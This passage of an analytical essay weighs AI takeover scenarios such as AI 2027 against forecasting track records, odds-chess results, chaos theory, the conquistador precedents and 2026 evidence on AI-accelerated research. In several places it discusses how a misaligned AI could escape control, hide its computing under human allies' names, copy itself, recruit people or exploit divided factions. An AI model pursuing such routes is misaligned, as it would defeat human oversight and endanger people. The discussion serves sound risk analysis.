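The studies suggest that people foresee what technology will be able to do better than they foresee its effects. Wise found this for predictions made between 1890 and 1940, and Arb's figures show the same pattern for the three novelists. Of the predictions Arb could settle, the novelists together got 110 of 216 (51%) right about technical capability, but only 61 of 173 (35%) right about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

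A forecaster can be right about a technology but wrong about how people will use it. In 1998, Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. The lines did get cheaper, but people bought mobile phones. Kay makes a similar point about automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which people did not want.

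However, physical capability is predictable only in some fields. Kahn and Wiener's prediction of human hibernation, for example, was among the worst on their list. Albright thinks their forecasts about computers did so well because the trends were already clear in 1967, with performance rising and costs falling every year. Quantities that change steadily are probably the easiest things to foresee. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion.

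Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends, but these are much easier to recognise afterwards. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler pointed to the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. That trend looked at least as impressive as the progress of computers, but ordinary passengers today fly no faster than they did then. Luu remarks that Toffler often named trends just before they stopped. The trends that *AI 2027* extends could stop too.

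None of these studies measured errors of timing separately, so the evidence on timing is weaker. Kurzweil mostly erred by expecting changes too soon. He expected telephones to translate conversations in the early 2000s, but when Luu graded the prediction in 2022, the technology was barely good enough to help a tourist. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that the annual gain in America was only about 0.2 years. But Kurzweil also predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

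Pessimists seem to have been no more accurate. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu looked at such writers only briefly, but found they made much the same mistakes as the optimists.

The record on institutions and daily life consists mainly of anecdotes. Wells foresaw the decline of marriage but not women's careers. Toffler expected companies and governments to replace their bureaucracies with loose temporary teams by 2020, but most did not. Such misses are a reason to be wary of the political chapters in AI scenarios, though no study has measured how much worse such predictions are than others.

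### The Age of Em

The economist Robin Hanson thinks forecasts of social life do badly because people rarely try to work them out properly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he made the most detailed attempt so far to describe a society of minds that are not biologically human. Hanson assumes a single new technology, which scans a person's brain in fine detail and runs a working model of it on a computer. He calls this model an em, short for emulation. An em remembers being the person and can do the same work, but anyone with the right hardware can copy it or run it faster. He then asks what standard economics, physics and other established fields imply about a world full of ems.

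Much of the book follows from ems being cheap to copy. If an employer can copy an excellent lawyer for the price of a computer, other lawyers have to compete with the copies, and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Employers want the best workers, so most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. The economy doubles every month or so, because factories can produce workers as well as machines. Humans no longer have jobs, but those with investments can live comfortably on them.

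A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so a tenth of a second's delay on a long-distance call feels like a minute and a half. Ems who want to talk to each other therefore crowd together in a few dense cities. Readers who accept Hanson's assumptions can check steps like this, which gives his scenario a great advantage over those of Wells and Kurzweil.

Hanson expected his book's analysis to be usefully informative in at least 30% of the futures that could follow if its main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of futures overall. These figures are modest for a long and confident book, and similar ones would be sensible for many AI scenarios. But "usefully informative" is such a loose standard that it would be hard to show that Hanson had failed to meet it.

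Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, argued in a review that Hanson's future was not strange enough. If engineers could edit ems to want only to work, little might remain of the friendships, leisure and rivalries that the book describes. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that owners would choose and train ems to be extremely docile, which would make their society much more like slavery. Hanson had assumed that engineers would understand emulated brains too poorly to change them much, at least at first. In the critics' view, even a well-established economic theory might fail for ems, because economists have tested their theories only on people whom nobody could copy or edit.

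AI trained on data has since advanced far faster than brain emulation, so Hanson was probably wrong about which technology would come first. The parts of his analysis that depend only on copying and speed could still apply, because companies can already run many copies of one AI system, and competition could push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computers. The parts about family, status and friendship depend on ems having human desires, which they inherit from the people whose brains were scanned. Someone writing a story about superhuman AI can't assume it has human desires, and has to decide what it wants before using standard social science to predict what it will do.

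## Whether the chess comparison holds in the real world

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict that a superhuman AI would win without knowing what it would want or do, just as we can predict that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves. The chess prediction is safe partly because the engine is so strong, but also because of how chess works.

| In chess | In the world | Effect on the prediction that the cleverer side wins |
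|---|---|---|
| The rules are fixed, and both players know them | Nobody knows everything the laws of nature allow | Helps whichever side discovers more |
| Both players see the whole board | Each side hides things, and neither knows all the facts | Makes upsets more common, but rewards skill at deception |
| The players start with equal forces | People start with nearly all the money, weapons and factories | Counts against the AI, at least at first |
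| Each player wants checkmate | An AI's aims are uncertain, and people want different things | Leaves it unclear whether there would be a contest, and what winning it would mean |
| Thousands of past games give each player a rating | Nobody has seen a contest of this kind | Leaves the gap in skill unmeasured |

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing", and chess is unusual partly because players can see the whole board. But skill can still help when information is hidden. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain fields in which the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success.

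How much a small advantage helps depends on the form of the contest. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round will win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time. But if people who catch a rogue AI shut it down for good, one defeat is final, and a long contest works against the AI. With a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty. The same arithmetic works against people if the AI can try repeatedly without being caught and needs to succeed only once.

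### How much material makes up for skill

Chess players have long evened up mismatched games by playing odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with a piece missing. This lets us measure how much material it takes to cancel a difference in skill.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the critic titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is d points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, so titotal should score about one point per 1.3 million even games. titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen, roughly broke even when it played without two bishops, and took about fifty games to win one when it played without a rook. titotal concluded that some imbalances are too great for any amount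 of intelligence to overcome, and that people might have such an advantage over a rogue AI if they discovered it early.

However, some chess programs test this better than Stockfish, which looks for moves that would hold up against perfect replies. A player who is a queen down has no such moves and needs to set problems that a human will probably get wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, pointed out that another program, trained against a model of strong human players, easily beats people of titotal's standard even when it starts without its queen.

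That program is a version of Leela Chess Zero, and it has improved quickly. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on one of the methods behind it, even the best engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when starting a piece down. The table shows the progress since then. A rating of 2500 is the usual standard for a grandmaster, and in blitz each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

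| Missing piece | Human side | Speed | Human wins, losses and draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, grandmaster, March 2024 | Mostly blitz | 6, 2, 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster, December 2024 | Mostly blitz | 1, 6, 7 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster, January 2025 | Slow | 2, 1, 5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster, mid-2025 | Blitz | 2, 7, 5 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | Slow | 5, 18, 8 |

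The first two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but between their matches the developers gave the program a network trained for odds games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported Benjamin's result in a forum exchange with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He added that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had just lost a blitz match at knight odds by 8.5 to 0.5. Nakamura's result is from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and the last row is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

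Extra material does make up for less skill, but how much depends heavily on time. The Jerusalem report estimates that when the program starts without a rook, it performs about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games. By the rating formula, a 600-point gain would take a side from scoring 50% of the points to scoring 97%. With plenty of time, a player rated about 2400 should break even against the program when it starts without a rook, and one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. An AI that thinks much faster than people would in effect be playing them at blitz, at least in contests where neither side has to wait for machines or factories.

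Extra material also helps little unless the players know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, governments could own every missile in the world and gain little from them if they couldn't tell which computers to target.

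The odds games are evidence against being sure that people's resources would protect them. The rules of chess are completely known and experts had studied the game for centuries, yet according to the Jerusalem report, nobody on the project imagined two years earlier that an engine could beat grandmasters by wide margins while playing without a rook. The improvement came largely from exploiting the way people play. *Search-contempt* reports that too much calculation made earlier versions worse at odds games, because they began to play as if against a perfect opponent.

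We can't tell from this what a rook corresponds to outside chess. People's initial advantage over a newly built AI would be far greater than a queen, since they would control its electricity. But captured chess pieces don't change sides, while an AI could earn money, copy itself and recruit people before anyone knew a contest had started. titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology all favour the cleverer side. The result therefore depends heavily on how early people notice, which a scenario writer has to decide and a reader can question.

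### What no planner can foresee

A chess engine can calculate far ahead because every move has an exact and known result. In much of the world, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Meteorologists can predict the weather fairly well for several days, but after about ten days their simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the time of year.

Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at size δ and doubles in every period of length τ. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size Δ, which takes

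T = τ × log₂(Δ/δ)

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. Greater intelligence can't recover details missing from the measurements, so many things would be unpredictable even to a superhuman AI.

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this idea against takeover stories in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expected AI to surpass people at tasks whose results somebody can check on completion, such as designing a bridge or breaking into a computer. But they thought its advantage would shrink for plans that take years and involve many people, because nobody can see far enough ahead for extra intelligence to matter much. They also argued that a scheming AI would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. To win, it would need to be better than those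 people at long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expected its advantage to be smallest.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores of Swedish men in various jobs. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If quick thinking were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But the same figures show that the heads of larger companies scored higher than the heads of smaller ones, which suggests that ability does help with long-term decisions. The data also cover only the human range, so they can't show what a much greater difference in ability would do.

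Barak and Edelman's point about practice is stronger. A program learning chess can try a move, see what happens and return to the same position millions of times, but nobody can restart a country to try another coup. Learning from final results alone also becomes much harder as plans get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of making the plan fail, a thousand-step plan succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the learner almost never sees one succeed.

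One reply is that people are still far from the limits of prediction. Sotala notes that in a large forecasting tournament, the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Another reply is that an agent can succeed without much foresight if it keeps correcting its course. A sailor can't predict the wind three weeks ahead, but can still cross an ocean. Suppose a boat's distance from its route doubles every day, starting at one kilometre. After ten days without steering, it will be 1,024 kilometres off, but if the sailor brings it back to within one kilometre each morning, it will never be more than two kilometres off.

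Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that covered every possibility, but that an AI could still win by reacting to events faster and better than people do. Strong chess players win this way too, since nobody can calculate a whole game from the first move. The argument from chaos therefore doesn't rule out world conquest by an AI.

However, people can also correct course. A government that doesn't understand an AI's plan can still restore a disabled power station, replace a compromised official or disconnect a data centre. An AI that has to keep intervening also gives people more chances to notice it and cut it off. A story in which an AI carries out a five-year plan without a setback is therefore less realistic than one in which several of its schemes fail and it recovers, provided the author explains why people didn't react effectively to the failures.

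### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger ones. Five years before *AI 2027*, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examined three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years he defeated an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

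Kokotajlo thinks these men had better technology than their opponents, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He infers that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons or powers of persuasion, even if it started with only a minuscule share of the world's resources. It could advise one group of people in a conflict with another and end up ruling both. The Race ending of *AI 2027* later used much the same idea.

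Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquistadors succeeded. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war between two other sons, and some estimates put deaths from the disease at 60% to 90% of the population. Many African states had no better technology than the Incas, but their people had much more resistance to these diseases, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

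Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no such help, and that a force outnumbered ten thousand to one would still be outnumbered a thousand to one if 90% of its opponents died. But this accounts only for the drop in numbers, and the army of a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may also lack commanders or food. He added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

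Local allies are an even bigger problem for the simple version of the story. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies were of similar size, and the Spaniards made up only about 1% of theirs. Most of the people who defeated the Aztecs were neighbours with their own reasons to hate them. Kokotajlo can answer that winning allies was part of the conquistadors' skill, and that the Spaniards still ended up ruling those allies. That is fair, but the analogy then gives much more support to a story in which an AI exploits an already divided world than to one in which a small force defeats a united opponent.

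The result was also much less certain than a game against Stockfish. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses, and he could easily have died there. In Yucatán, where the Spaniards had to depend on many small, unreliable allies, they never controlled the whole peninsula. Kokotajlo found Afonso by looking for another successful conqueror, so his three cases can show that such conquests are possible but not how often they succeed. They also provide little evidence about intelligence, since the Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they conquered.

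### A very large number of ordinary minds

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI population could overpower humanity even if no single AI was more capable than a skilled person. His argument relies on the fact that training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI, in about 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers.

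By comparison, the Agent-4 copies in *AI 2027* are fewer but faster, and together they do as much thinking as about 15 million people, not counting the better quality of their work.

Karnofsky's version makes it much easier to judge whether a scenario is realistic, because people know roughly what skilled programmers, traders and spies can do, but not what a superintelligence could do. They can ask what a hundred million such experts could achieve over the internet. For example, the AI systems in his version need computers that people can't switch off. The systems might pay human allies to rent buildings and servers under the allies' names, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Security experts and police officers have seen people try similar things, so they can say where such a plan would probably fail.

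The argument still depends on the AI systems all wanting to overthrow people and working together to do it, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of discussion. The number of copies doesn't establish this. If half of them worked loyally for human governments, people would have an enormous army of their own. This is also his main disagreement with Barak and Edelman, who expect people's AI tools to stay on their side, while Karnofsky thinks those tools might join the others. Who is right depends on what training does to an AI's aims and on whether copies made by rival companies would trust one another, so comparing intelligence or numbers can't settle it.

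### Routes that experts had missed

The chess argument assumes that a more capable mind will find good moves that people overlook. In 2026, AI did this outside games. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result, and that they withdrew their method the day after Anthropic announced the attack.

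The attack roughly halves a number called the block size. An attacker's work grows exponentially with that number, so halving it reduces the work to about the square root of what it was. If an attack used to need 2¹²⁸ steps, it would now need about 2⁶⁴, some eighteen billion billion times fewer.

At about the same time, OpenAI released a batch of AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of how hard it is for players who share quantum particles to win many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen (2026), a computer scientist who had spent a couple of years on that problem in graduate school, reacted with amazement and mixed feelings in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Earlier that year, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős using ideas from a distant field.

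These results make it hard to argue that experts would already have thought of any good route an AI could find. They don't show that an AI would find routes people couldn't understand even after seeing them, which is the stronger claim Arbital makes with its air conditioner example. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack, and mathematicians improved on the Erdős result within weeks. People also chose the targets. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts of Anthropic's researchers, who complained that the models tended to think the problem was impossible and needed a lot of encouragement to try.

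Mathematics and cryptography also resemble chess in the ways that matter most. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and an attack either recovers the secret key or doesn't. The AI can fail a thousand times with little consequence, and the problem doesn't change in response. In politics or war, each attempt uses substantial resources and may warn the other side. It can take years to learn whether a policy worked, and historians may still disagree. Skill at finding proofs is therefore only weak evidence of skill at winning over a cabinet or defeating an army.

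Breaking into computers lies between the two. It has a clear test of success, and an AI can practise on copies of the software, but defenders may notice the real attack and respond. The escape in the Sable story and the theft of computing power in many others depend on this skill, so those steps now have better support than the treaties and wars that follow. But defenders can use the same skill first. The people running the AI wanted to find HAWK's weakness and told HAWK's designers about it, so it came to light before anyone had put the method into use.

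## How recent AI scenarios have fared against events

Readers cannot derive a success rate for AI scenarios from the record of forecasts made before 2020, but they can now compare some of these scenarios with events. *What 2026 Looks Like* has reached its final year, and people have been checking *AI 2027* against events for twenty months.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024 on the scale Arb used for predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

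| Year | Right | Unclear or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The share falls each year, as expected, since each year of a story builds on the one before. Kokotajlo's prediction of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was among his best. He said about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and one of that year's large models used about 3 × 10²⁵. He also correctly predicted that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within a year or so. He wrongly predicted that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage. The grader rated all seven wrong claims as at least speculative for 2021.

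The grader spent only about an hour on this check, had to decide which sentences of a story counted as predictions, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was then working on *AI 2027*. The average grade was well above Asimov's, but Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society.

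Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk went through the whole scenario with Kokotajlo and reached much the same view in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Kokotajlo had predicted that America would restrict China's access to chips in 2024, but this happened in 2022. He had also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer and in teams, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

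His biggest miss was AI propaganda. In the story, political groups use AI to persuade and censor on a growing scale from 2024, until liberals and conservatives in the West rely on entirely separate technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". He used to attribute the miss to governments and parties being slow to use the technology for bad purposes, but he now doubts that explanation. He noted that the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so the effect could be larger than it looks, but he concluded that he was probably just wrong.

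Another of Kokotajlo's wrong predictions is more useful for judging scenarios. He expected developers to produce AI agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Agents arrived in 2025, as he had predicted, but developers had trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. A company that planned around his scenario would have been ready for agents, but would have wasted any money it invested in game-playing AI.

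### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team put far more numbers into *AI 2027*, and in February 2026 they graded the ones about 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace of progress. To find it for one measure, take the level that the real world has reached, see how long the scenario took to get there, and divide by how long it really took:

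pace = time in the scenario ÷ time in reality

The scenario begins in April 2025, and its leading company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October. Two or three months of the story therefore took about six months in reality, which is a third to a half of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
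| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress fell most clearly short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and it rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13.

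Overall, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 65%. A plain average over all fifteen numerical predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, where the world was mostly on schedule. The project preferred to average within each category first because it considers computing power a weaker sign of AI progress than what AI can do with it. This choice is reasonable, and it produced the lower score.

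Two of the measures show how hard it is to say what the scenario predicted. One is the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Progress was at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when measured against a typical run of the team's original model, but 0.66 times when measured against the graph they had published, which contained the error that titotal noticed. The other is the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The team graded it as behind, but mostly because they had come to think that AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their old estimate for the spring.

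The pace of events so far also gives rough new dates for later ones. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The scenario's progress from automated programming to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years.

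They judged most of the claims without numbers to be on schedule, but some of these deserve little credit. They admit that a long passage about how companies train and test their models was already true when they published it. A better prediction was that in 2025 agents would impress people in demonstrations, make ridiculous mistakes in practice, and find few regular users. They may have been wrong to claim that AI systems would no longer do anything as alarming as in 2023 and 2024 unless a user provoked them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

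By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Checks by other people

People who grade their own forecasts choose which sentences to count and how to combine the results. Kokotajlo's team published their figures and pointed out their own mistakes, which makes bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

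AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks by the middle of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, reports that on 3 October an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the level that the scenario gives for August. The agent took a revised version of the test, which the post treats as interchangeable with the original.

Johannes Haus, a consultant, has broken the scenario into 66 testable claims and tracks them publicly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that until November Haus put progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace, close to the authors' own figure.

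FutureSearch, which had made its own forecasts of some key numbers in *AI 2027*, was more doubtful than the scenario's team from the start. In 2025 its forecasters expected a superhuman coder in 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved this to 2031 and listed events that its author found uncomfortably close to the scenario. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and a later model stays inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic attributed this ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning, and gave the model to only about forty organisations.

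Some of the other parallels are looser. In the story, people with sympathies for AI safety lose their jobs or their influence in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US Defense Secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge then blocked the decision. In both cases officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but anyone who compares a long story with a year of news will find some resemblances. The update's author accepts that nobody can count how many details of a story came true. FutureSearch also saw little sign of China, which has a major part in the plot. Given this evidence, moving the forecast by one year is a modest and sensible response.

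MIT Technology Review published its own check of the scenario in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, the scenario was largely right about the leading companies' revenue, spending on data centres, the electricity AI uses, and AI's skill at programming and hacking. It did much worse on AI's effects. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the stock market had not risen by the predicted 30%, and the predicted protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington had not happened. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute added that the promised productivity gains had not appeared either.

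The 2021 scenario and the older forecasts that Arb and Wise graded show the same split, so accuracy about test scores and revenue is little reason to trust a takeover story's political predictions.

The record is comparable for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall away. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later.

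### How the authors' own dates moved

While others graded the story, its authors kept revising their forecasts. They now mostly forecast when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The table shows their median dates.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
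| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During 2025 both had moved their dates later, because they had improved their models and progress seemed a little slow. The Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the team now expected AI to program by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Within a few months, they had moved their dates most of the way back.

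Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why they had changed direction. METR had revised its measurements, and newer models were continuing the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. Precise forecast dates can therefore depend heavily on personal judgements like this one.

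In August Lifland and colleagues added a method that relies less on the shape of METR's curve. It starts from how much faster AI makes programmers and assumes that the extra speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But Anthropic's employees had typically reported a speed-up of 4 times in an April survey. With that figure, the extra speed only has to grow from 3 to 19, which takes about 13 months and moves the arrival to September 2027. Kokotajlo gave the survey less weight because he thought employees probably exaggerate.

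Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and critics were too quick to treat the delays of 2025 as an admission of failure. But both medians moved about two years earlier in seven months, so no single date deserved much trust. The authors' ranges were also wide. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027, and another 10% that one would arrive only after October 2070.

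### The estimate that surprised the authors

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. This finding is the main reason the authors' dates moved again. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

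Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests to measure AI progress grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less well adapted to tests than other companies' models.

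Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. They are much less sure of their estimate that AI accounts for 80% of it, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify part of the conclusion.

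A few days later, Lifland and colleagues worked out what this meant for *AI 2027* and concluded that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its old rate. That is roughly the old rate of 1 plus 80% of METR's increase of 0.9. In the scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress this much until five months later. The research speed-up, which had been behind the scenario's schedule in February, was therefore ahead of it nine months later.

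"Five months ahead" refers only to this one measure, but the measure matters more than most, because the whole second half of the story depends on AI that speeds up its own development. A speed-up of 1.7 may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it isn't. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning goes like this:

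1. AI improves when companies use more computing power in training and when researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, these have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, the rate at which they find better methods grows with the square root of their labour. To triple that rate with the same experiments, they need nine times the labour, and to double it they need four times.
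3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it, perhaps ten times their unaided speed.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial that Newsroom America mentions, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

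The authors had not expected this. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows this closely, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and wondered why others had ignored company employees who had been warning of this for months.

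When a measurement shows something a forecaster gave a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement was wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 for the whole acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues' model allowed for something near that. The forecasters mostly accepted the measurement and looked for faults in their model, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Their April 2025 story was closer to the truth on this point than the model they refined over the next sixteen months.

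They then re-estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Keeping only the runs of their model that agreed with METR's figure gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees reported gave mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so they support one another less than they appear to. If those sources are misleading, most of the dates are too early. Overall, the authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work better than the leading experts would exist before 2028.

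### Forecasters who wrote no story

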